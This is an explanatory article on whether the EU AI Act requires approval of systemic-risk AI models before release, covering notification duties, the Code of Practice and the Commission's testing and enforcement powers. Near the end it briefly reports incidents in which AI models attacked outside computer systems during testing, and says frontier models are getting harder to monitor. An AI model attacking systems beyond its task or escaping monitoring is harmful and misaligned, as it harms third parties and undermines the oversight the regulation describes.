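# Does the EU Approve Systemic-Risk AI Models Before Release? What the AI Act Requires and What Pre-Market Testing Can Show

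## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as filtering job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It puts extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

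According to a common account of those extra duties, the most capable models must pass a rigorous evaluation before the EU approves their use. The account joins three premises:

1. The companies that develop these models must evaluate them rigorously.
2. The evaluation comes before anyone in the EU uses the model.
3. A public authority then approves the use, and without its approval nobody may lawfully use the model.

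The Act supports the premise about evaluation and largely supports the premise about timing. Companies must address risks that arise as early as development, but this duty continues after release, and the Act sets no test date or passing score. The premise about approval has no basis in the Act, because no authority has to approve such a model before a company releases it in the EU.

The legislators wrote a requirement for advance permission into the Act where they wanted one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes such a requirement in Article 5. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only after a judge or an independent authority has authorised it, except in urgent cases. The chapter on general-purpose models has no such rule.

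### Why the claim is plausible

Officials and journalists have used words that invite the stronger reading. On 14 September 2026, reporters asked Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission (the EU's executive body), about a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to slow down. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters dispatch, reported his answer that the EU favours innovation, but companies have to prove that their services are safe for citizens in order to operate in the bloc. The newspaper's teaser for the dispatch read "Prove safety before deployment". Regnier's reported answer does not include the word "before", but a reader who saw only the teaser could reasonably suppose that someone in Brussels checks the proof and then approves the release.

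Longer accounts of the briefing suggest otherwise. In the quotations in Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, Regnier put the burden of proof on the companies and welcomed AI services that comply fully with the Act, but he described no procedure in which the Commission examines the proof and permits a sale. According to a Turkish report, *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine güvenlik yükümlülüğü hatırlatması*, he also told reporters that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has access to most of the most advanced models and tests them. Access to only most of these models fits badly with an approval regime, in which the agency would need access to every model on sale.

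News coverage of the Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, adds to the confusion. The summary line of *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, says the Commission "can evaluate models before release". A Russian headline, *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026), likewise announced a right to check models before launch. Both describe something the Commission may do. Even if its power does cover unreleased models, a company doesn't have to wait for the result of an evaluation before releasing one.

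Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that it warned could help hackers. Brussels Signal (2026) reported in May that the Commission had met with the company several times without gaining access to the model. An EU spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access "if needed" once enforcement powers began. That wording also suggests that the Commission does not have to approve every advanced model, since approval would always require access. The evidence is modest, because the release was limited and the powers had not yet started.

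The most understandable source of the confusion is the Act itself. The European Commission, in its general questions and answers on the Act, explains that providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for selecting job candidates, must put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before they reach the market. Under the Omnibus, the Commission becomes responsible for some of these assessments. The common account applies these rules, which concern AI systems, to models.

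### Models, systems, providers and the market

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. Article 3 of the Act calls it a general-purpose AI model if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for building into many different systems or applications. The European Commission's earlier set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cites a rough indicator from the Act's preamble: at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and training on a large amount of data. An AI system is the product that people use, such as ChatGPT with its interface, tools and filters. The GPT model inside it is a general-purpose model.

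The Act's requirements for systems depend on the context of use, as the European Commission explains, while its duties for general-purpose models apply however the model is later used. The classification of high-risk systems rests on "intended purpose", a legal term that applies to systems. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test it against.

The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A company based outside the EU, such as an American or Chinese one, is also a provider if it offers a model in the EU.

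"Placing on the market" means making a model available on the EU market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A company also does this if it builds the model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU. The Act's preamble exempts some models that a company uses only in its internal processes, but not the most capable models.

"Before use" in the common account is therefore vaguer than the legal event, placing on the market. A developer's staff may work with a model for months before outsiders can buy access. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before placing on the market, but the European Commission reads the Act as still imposing some duties during that period. Several duties refer to the development phase, explicitly or implicitly, and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from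 "the development" of the model. The Commission also gives a practical reason for models that anyone can download. Once a company has published the model's parameters, others can remove its safeguards, so the provider may have to assess and reduce the risks beforehand. This is why the premise about timing is largely right, but the Commission itself said the question needed further clarification, and an exemption for pre-release testing is in tension with a duty to assess risks before release.

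### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The extra duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Such a risk significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through products that others build on the models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

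Under Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces with the related parts of the preamble, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. No one has to find that the particular model is dangerous. The standard changes as the technology advances, so a model at the frontier today may be well behind it in two years.

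Capability is hard to measure directly, so the Act uses a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that copes with very large and very small values. The threshold is a total amount of work and says nothing about speed. A processor performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to do 10^25 of them; ten thousand such processors working together at full rate would need less than twelve days. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would then take

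6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

just over the line. The European Commission, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of training at this scale in the tens of millions of euros.

Besides the main training run, the preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data and for fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model to its tasks), so long as these steps serve to improve the model before deployment. That description does not cover the computation a deployed model uses to answer its users.

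The threshold is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a model trained with enormous computation can still be mediocre. The legislators knew this. The preamble calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and adds that people may better understand a model's full range of capabilities only after it has reached the market. A test before release may therefore not settle how dangerous a model is. Compute is still useful as an early warning, because companies plan and reserve it before training starts.

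Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition in Article 51 or the provider learns that it will. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission while it is still training the model. The notice gives the Commission time to prepare and to open discussions, but neither article requires the provider to wait for an answer.

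A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. If it concludes that the model isn't among the most advanced, it may lift the presumption.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can reach. A provider that disagrees may ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation and must give new,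 detailed reasons. The Commission may also revise the threshold as the technology changes.

### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. National authorities supervise many AI systems, but only the Commission has authority over general-purpose models. The Office is small. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from August 2026, cited a Commission official who put its staff at about 145. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated in the same report that about 35 staff work on the most powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that 38 more people were joining as enforcement began.

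The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drew it up in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

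Signing the Code is not certification. While the Code was still in draft, the European Commission explained that following it would be a way to demonstrate compliance but would not create a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Office may take a provider's commitments into account when it monitors the company or sets a fine. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

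### The dates

The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the extra duties for systemic-risk models, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines or other measures until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under these powers in late August.

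Under Article 111(3), providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any model they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. One company may therefore offer an older model still in its transition period and a newer one to which every duty already applies.

The Omnibus delayed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including conformity assessments, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which had by then been in force for almost a year. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unsigned guide to the amendments, notes that nothing already in force "was rolled back". As of October 2026, providers of new systemic-risk models must already evaluate them, but the pre-market checks that people sometimes mistake for a model approval have not yet begun.

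## Approval, certification and notification: which one applies

People often use "approval" for several kinds of official control. Five matter here: approval by a public authority, certification by an outside body, self-assessment with a declaration, notification, and intervention after release. They differ in who decides that the product may go on sale, whether the company may sell it anyway if it gets no answer, who has to prove what, and what happens if the product fails.

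### Five forms of control

Medicines are the clearest case of approval. No company may market a medicine in the EU without an authorisation. For many new medicines, the company applies to the European Medicines Agency and submits its laboratory, manufacturing and clinical-trial data. Under Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, a committee of the agency has up to 210 days to give its opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The European Commission then decides, and its decision is valid in every member state. The company must show that the medicine is safe, effective and of good quality. If it fails to, the Commission refuses the application, even if nobody has shown that the medicine does harm. If the deadline passes without a decision, the company still may not market the medicine.

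The other forms differ from approval on at least one of the four questions.

| Form of control | Who decides on release | Does silence block release? | Who must prove what | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A public authority | Yes | The company, that its product meets the standard | No sale |
| Certification | An officially recognised outside body | Yes | The company, to that body | No sale until the company has fixed the product |
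| Self-assessment | The company | No, since nobody else has to answer | The company, in a file that it keeps for inspectors | The company may not sell; if it does, authorities can act later |
| Notification | The company | No, unless the law adds a waiting period | The company, that its information is correct | A penalty for failing to notify |
| Intervention after release | The company at first; an authority can step in later | No | Usually the authority, that the company broke the law | An order to correct or withdraw the product, or a fine |

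EU law calls the outside bodies that certify products "notified bodies". Most are private testing companies that a member state has examined and designated, and the provider usually chooses and pays the body. A product that needs a certificate can't be released without one, just as a medicine can't be released without authorisation. But a notified body only checks the product against a list of requirements, while a medicines regulator also weighs the benefits for patients against the risks.

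A notification only informs the authority unless the law also imposes a waiting period. Under the EU Merger Regulation, for example, large companies must notify the Commission of a planned merger and wait for clearance before completing it. If the Commission misses its deadline, normally 25 working days for a first review, the merger counts as cleared.

Intervention after a product's release can be as drastic as refusing to approve it beforehand. OpenAI needed no permission to offer ChatGPT in Italy, but in March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and the service was unavailable there for about a month.

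The burden of proof is separate from whether a company may release a model when the regulator has not responded, and the common account confuses the two. Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, was referring to the burden of proof when he said that companies have to prove their services safe. A law can require that proof without making companies wait for the regulator to decide whether it is sufficient.

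### High-risk systems: mostly self-assessment

Most AI systems face none of these controls before release. While preparing the original proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85 per cent of systems could go on sale without any requirement under the Act. High-risk systems need a check first, which in most cases the provider carries out.

The Act defines two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists the first group, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and border control. The second group involves products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment.

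For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes self-assessment. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and uses its own technical documentation to check that the tool does too. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking, and registers the tool in an EU database. No official has to review the documentation before the tool is sold. A provider that finds that its tool fails the assessment may not sell it, but compliance with this rule depends on the provider's honesty until an inspector checks.

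The remaining area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, sorting people into categories by their bodily features, and emotion recognition. Here a provider may assess its own system only if it has followed harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body. The standards for high-risk systems are late. If neither the standards nor the Commission's specifications are available when the rules start to apply, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need that certificate.

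When the police or the immigration or asylum authorities are to use the biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. In this case a public authority does decide before release, but only on a system built for one kind of use.

For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, rewrote this rule. A manufacturer does not need an outside body's assessment merely because its product has high-risk AI as a safety component. If the product law lets the manufacturer skip that assessment by following harmonised standards, it may still do so, provided it also follows standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

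After the delay, these checks start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the sections that define high-risk systems, set their requirements and oblige providers to have them assessed. They did not postpone the section containing Article 43, but the article has nothing to apply to until those dates. Systems already on the market by then generally do not need the assessment unless their providers significantly change the design.

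### Systemic-risk models: notification and continuing duties

The Act requires notification for systemic-risk models, and Article 52 adds no waiting period. The provider must send the Commission information showing why the model meets the condition for classification. According to the preamble, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act* reproduces, early notice is especially important for models that the provider intends to release as open source, because the measures the Act requires may be harder to take after such a release.

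The only decision the Commission may have to make before release is whether to accept a provider's challenge to the classification. If it rejects the challenge, the extra duties remain but the provider can still release the model. The presumption stands while the Commission considers the arguments, so the lack of a decision neither suspends the duties nor delays the launch.

A provider that fails to notify the Commission breaks the law and risks a fine, but its model does not become illegal for lack of a permit, because no permit exists. Once the Commission learns of the model, it may designate it as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of these models. Listing a model records its classification and does not mean that anyone has found it safe.

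Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider carries out this work and receives no certificate for it.

A notified body could not issue such a certificate anyway. The Omnibus added Annex XIV to the Act, which lists the kinds of AI for which a notified body can seek designation. Its codes cover AI in regulated products, biometric systems and various underlying technologies. One of the technology codes covers generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models", but no code covers a model on its own.

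Article 53(4) of the AI Act deals with providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice". The approval applies to the code, which many companies can follow, and not to any particular model. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could approve a code by a formal legal act. It now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

If a provider follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard, its other means of compliance are "for assessment by the Commission". In January 2024 the legal scholar Cornelia Kutterer analysed the provisional political deal on the Act, working from a leaked draft. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) wrote that providers of systemic-risk models outside a code would have to show alternative means "for Commission approval". If her summary follows the draft's wording, lawmakers replaced "approval" with the weaker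 "assessment" before the Act became law. Under the earlier wording, the Commission would have approved only the provider's method of complying, and only for providers that stayed outside a code.

### The near exception in the Omnibus

One provision comes closer to the common account. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft of the Omnibus, the Commission was to "organise and carry out pre-market conformity assessments and tests" of certain high-risk systems, though it could delegate this work to notified bodies.

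Parliament and the Council kept the provision as Article 75(1e) but changed who carries out the assessments. The AI Office is responsible for them, and the Commission "shall entrust" them to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can take the task away from a body that does it badly. A shortage of staff may explain the change. The Commission had estimated that, under the draft as it stood, its new supervisory tasks and a testing environment for companies would require 53 full-time staff, and that it could find only 15 of them by moving people internally.

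This procedure is close to approval for the systems it covers, but very few systems are likely to fall under it. The provider has to show that its system complies, and a body acting for the Commission decides before release whether it does. The system stays off the market if it fails or if the body makes no decision.

The rule covers high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment under Article 43 and belong to one of two groups. The larger group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. This group excludes AI in regulated products, AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The other group consists of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, and those exclusions do not apply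 to it.

That last condition excludes most of the remaining cases because, within Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, according to the preamble to the EU's Omnibus. For companies that build on their own models, Article 75(1e) therefore covers only biometric systems.

How an AI system is assessed depends on what it is for and who built it, not on how powerful its underlying model is. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build a product that reads shoppers' emotions from camera images. If the company has not followed harmonised standards, a notified body must assess the product on the Commission's behalf. If an unrelated firm licenses the model and builds the same product, also without following the standards, a notified body must still assess it, but not on the Commission's behalf. If the original company uses the model to build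 a hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the tool, but only the company assesses it. A chatbot that the company does not intend for any high-risk use needs no such assessment. Nobody certifies the model itself in any of these cases.

### Why the lawmakers chose duties for providers

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained almost nothing on models. Kutterer explains that it followed the pattern of EU product-safety law and treated the provider of a finished AI system much like the manufacturer of a machine. Companies that supplied pre-trained models only had to cooperate, as appropriate, with those who built or used the systems. At the time, the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for single tasks, such as sorting images. It expected the makers of high-risk systems to get any information they needed from their suppliers.

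That arrangement suited general-purpose models badly, because one model could end up in thousands of products that its developer had never heard of. In the Council, where the member states negotiated, the draft under the Slovenian presidency in late 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency added a separate title for it in 2022. On 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council agreed to extend some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and left the details to a later act. Developers could have avoided these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms.

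Parliament had moved more slowly and could take ChatGPT into account. In June 2023 it adopted a text with duties for developers of "foundation models", an older name for roughly the same thing. Its draft Article 28b required the provider to ensure, before making a model available, that the model met requirements on design, testing and risk reduction, and to involve independent experts in the evaluation. The text was demanding, but it left the decision on release with the provider.

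Negotiations nearly broke down over this part of the Act in late 2023. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models themselves and wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A deal in December set basic duties for all general-purpose models and additional ones for models with systemic risk. Kutterer traces the deal's substance largely to Parliament and its structure to the Council, with elements from two recent laws on digital platforms. One of these, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, but they don't need permission to operate. Article 55 works in much the same way for models with systemic risk.

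The dispute was over whether providers should have binding duties or regulate themselves. According to Kutterer's account of the successive positions, neither the Council nor Parliament proposed that an authority should approve each model. The duties for providers were a compromise between Parliament's text and what three large governments wanted, not what was left of an abandoned plan for approval.

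Practical limits also make the choice understandable. Kutterer pointed to uncertainty about how to benchmark models and to the resources needed to supervise advanced ones. An approving authority would have needed reliable tests and people to run them, and the AI Office did not yet exist in December 2023. These limits don't prove that lawmakers considered approval and rejected it for those reasons.

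### One model from training plan to release

Suppose an American company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, which by the earlier rule of thumb takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. On 1 February 2027 it settles the plan and reserves the computers. It now knows the model will cross the threshold, so it has until 15 February to notify the Commission. It can start training on 1 March without permission, whether or not the Commission has replied.

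The company uses ten thousand processors, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and manages to keep them at 40 per cent of their full rate. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold after

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. By then, on 29 March, the model has processed some 8.3 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens. The company may carry on without asking anyone, and the run ends on 4 April. Had the company misjudged its plan and noticed only on 29 March that it had crossed the line, its notice would have been due by 12 April, a week after the end of the run.

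From April to June the company fine-tunes the model and, as Article 55 requires, evaluates it and works to reduce its risks. If its testers find that the model gives real help with cyberattacks, the company must reduce this risk, for instance by adding safeguards and restricting access, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission may disagree and use its enforcement powers, but the company does not need its agreement before releasing the model. If the company follows the Code of Practice, it also prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, but the Act does not require it to wait for the Office's reply.

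A provider from outside the EU must still appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market. The representative can be a private firm, and it is the only outside party that has to consent, by accepting the mandate. The company must also have a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content, information for customers who build on the model, and technical documentation ready in case the AI Office asks for it. On 1 July the company opens access to European customers without having needed any authority's consent.

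Consent is required only for certain products built on the model. In January 2028 a Dutch firm launches a hiring tool based on the model, having assessed the tool in-house and signed the declaration. The American company wants to launch an emotion reader for shops in the same month, but it has not followed harmonised standards, so it must wait for a notified body, acting for the Commission, to certify the product. By then the model inside has been on sale in the EU for six months.

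## What the Commission can do before and after release

The American company in the last example launched its model without anyone's consent. The Commission could still have questioned the company or tested the model, and after the launch it could have told the company to stop offering the model. Whether the Commission could have blocked the launch is debatable.

The Commission's enforcement powers come from Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the Act. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice. The AI Office may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough.

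### From questions to fines

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, it may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect an infringement. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its own work.

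The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself in two cases, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Office may test any general-purpose model if it can't tell from the provider's answers whether the provider complies. It may also test a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel may issue such an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must give its reasons. The Office doesn't have to test the model after an alert, and the words "in particular" mean that it can also test without one.

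How much such a test reveals depends on the access the company gives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The Commission may demand far more than the interface that customers use:

- the model's weights (its parameters) and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
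- the means to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. The provider can object to an appointment if it gives reasons.

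Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties for all general-purpose models and the duty to appoint a representative. It may ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. It may also ask a provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these measures are called "requests", a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

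The power to request compliance under Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for skipping the required evaluation, but could not use this power to tell it to carry one out. A request to reduce a risk requires a prior evaluation, but a request to withdraw the model, which is more drastic, only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

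A case may also end in an agreement. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

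The Commission can back its other powers with fines, which Article 101 of the AI Act caps at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer an information request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure under Article 93. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

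The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in a fixed order. It can evaluate a systemic-risk model without sending questions first, and it can request a withdrawal before it opens proceedings for a fine.

### Whether the Commission can stop a first release

Timing matters most for models that anyone can download. A recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already saved, so an order to keep such a model off the market is fully effective only if it comes before release.

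The argument against such a power starts from the Act's definitions. In the annotated edition of the Act published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, *Article 101* quotes the definition of a provider as a body that develops a model and "places it on the market". On a literal reading, a company that has not yet released anything is not a provider, and the powers in Articles 91 to 93 apply only to providers. The definition of a general-purpose model, which the edition also reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

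The wording of Article 93 gives this reading some support. The Act defines "withdrawal" as stopping an AI system in the supply chain from being sold on, and "recall" as taking back or disabling a system that users already have. Both terms apply to a product that has already left its maker.

However, the Act also uses "provider" for companies that have not released the model in question. Article 52, for example, requires the provider to notify the Commission, sometimes before training begins, which would make little sense if nobody became a provider until release. The exclusion for research also looks narrower in the preamble. According to gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), it covers models that a company uses before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A finished model that a company's staff already use for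 everyday work doesn't obviously fit that description.

Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available" of a model. Read literally, this can cover a first release, because placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time.

The strongest textual support for a power to act before release is Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation. It lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". "Preventing" naturally refers to stopping something that has not happened yet. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence at first sight points to one, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

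But this clause doesn't settle the question. If the Act's duties did not apply to an unreleased model, its developer could not have infringed them. "Preventing" could also refer to further supply of a model already on sale. An implementing regulation can only set out how the Commission uses powers the Act gives it, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft as a procedural text without new substantive obligations. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 don't mention interim measures, so a company facing such an order could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

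The Commission has said more publicly about companies' duties and its own access to models than about blocking a release. In April 2026 reporters asked about Anthropic's models, some of which the company did not yet offer in the EU. According to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026), Regnier answered that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice, which included an obligation to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". He was describing a company's duty under a voluntary code, not a Commission power to block a release. The Commission's promise in May to obtain access to Mythos if needed suggests that it believes it can examine a model before general release, though Anthropic might have released Mythos more widely by the time the Commission's powers began.

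According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should, in her opinion, not put it on the market. She didn't say that the Commission could forbid the release.

The Commission has a stronger legal basis for investigating an unreleased model than for blocking its release. Article 92 does not specify whether a model must already be on sale, and the AI Office would struggle to supervise the duties to notify the Commission and reduce risks during development if it had to wait for the launch. A ban on a first release would rest mainly on the phrase "restrict the making available" and on an interim-measures clause that no court has yet interpreted.

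### How restricting a model differs from approving it

Even if the Commission can block a first release, the Act doesn't require approval. Suppose the American company plans to launch on 1 July 2027 and sends its Model Report to the AI Office on 15 June, and the Office doubts that the safeguards against cyberattacks work. An authority that had to approve the model could ask for more tests and keep it off the market in the meantime.

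Under the Act, the Commission would have 16 days to intervene. To use the interim-measures clause, it would need evidence of an infringement and of an urgent risk of serious damage, and it would have to adopt a decision it could defend in court. If its experts were still studying the report on 1 July, the company could launch.

The difference is greatest when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The Commission needs grounds to intervene, so unresolved doubt at the AI Office doesn't keep the model off the market.

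If an approving authority had too few experts, models would queue for a decision. When short of staff, the AI Office can instead choose a few models to examine, and companies can release the rest without waiting for it. If the Commission has not restricted a model, it may have found no reason to, or it may not have examined it.

### The record up to late November 2026

The Commission first used its new powers within a month, on 29 August 2026, when the AI Office sent two sets of information requests. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety and security, with questions on how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor them after release. The other set went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.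 The office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law.

Reports differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq says more than 30 received the copyright questions alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both sets. Virkkunen herself put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so Mondaq probably gave the total for both sets as the copyright figure.

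The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She also said the Commission had sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work, because the most advanced models are becoming harder to assess and assessing them takes expertise and time. Arab 48 reported that month that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not prove that a company broke the law.

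In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after incidents in which their models attacked outside computer systems during testing. The news outlet Rapporteur reported the request, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises its report. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

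Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions no Commission evaluation, restriction or fine. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Board met on 18 November, and the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists AI incidents among the topics but doesn't mention such a consultation. This is weak evidence that no evaluation was planned, since the Commission might not announce one in advance.

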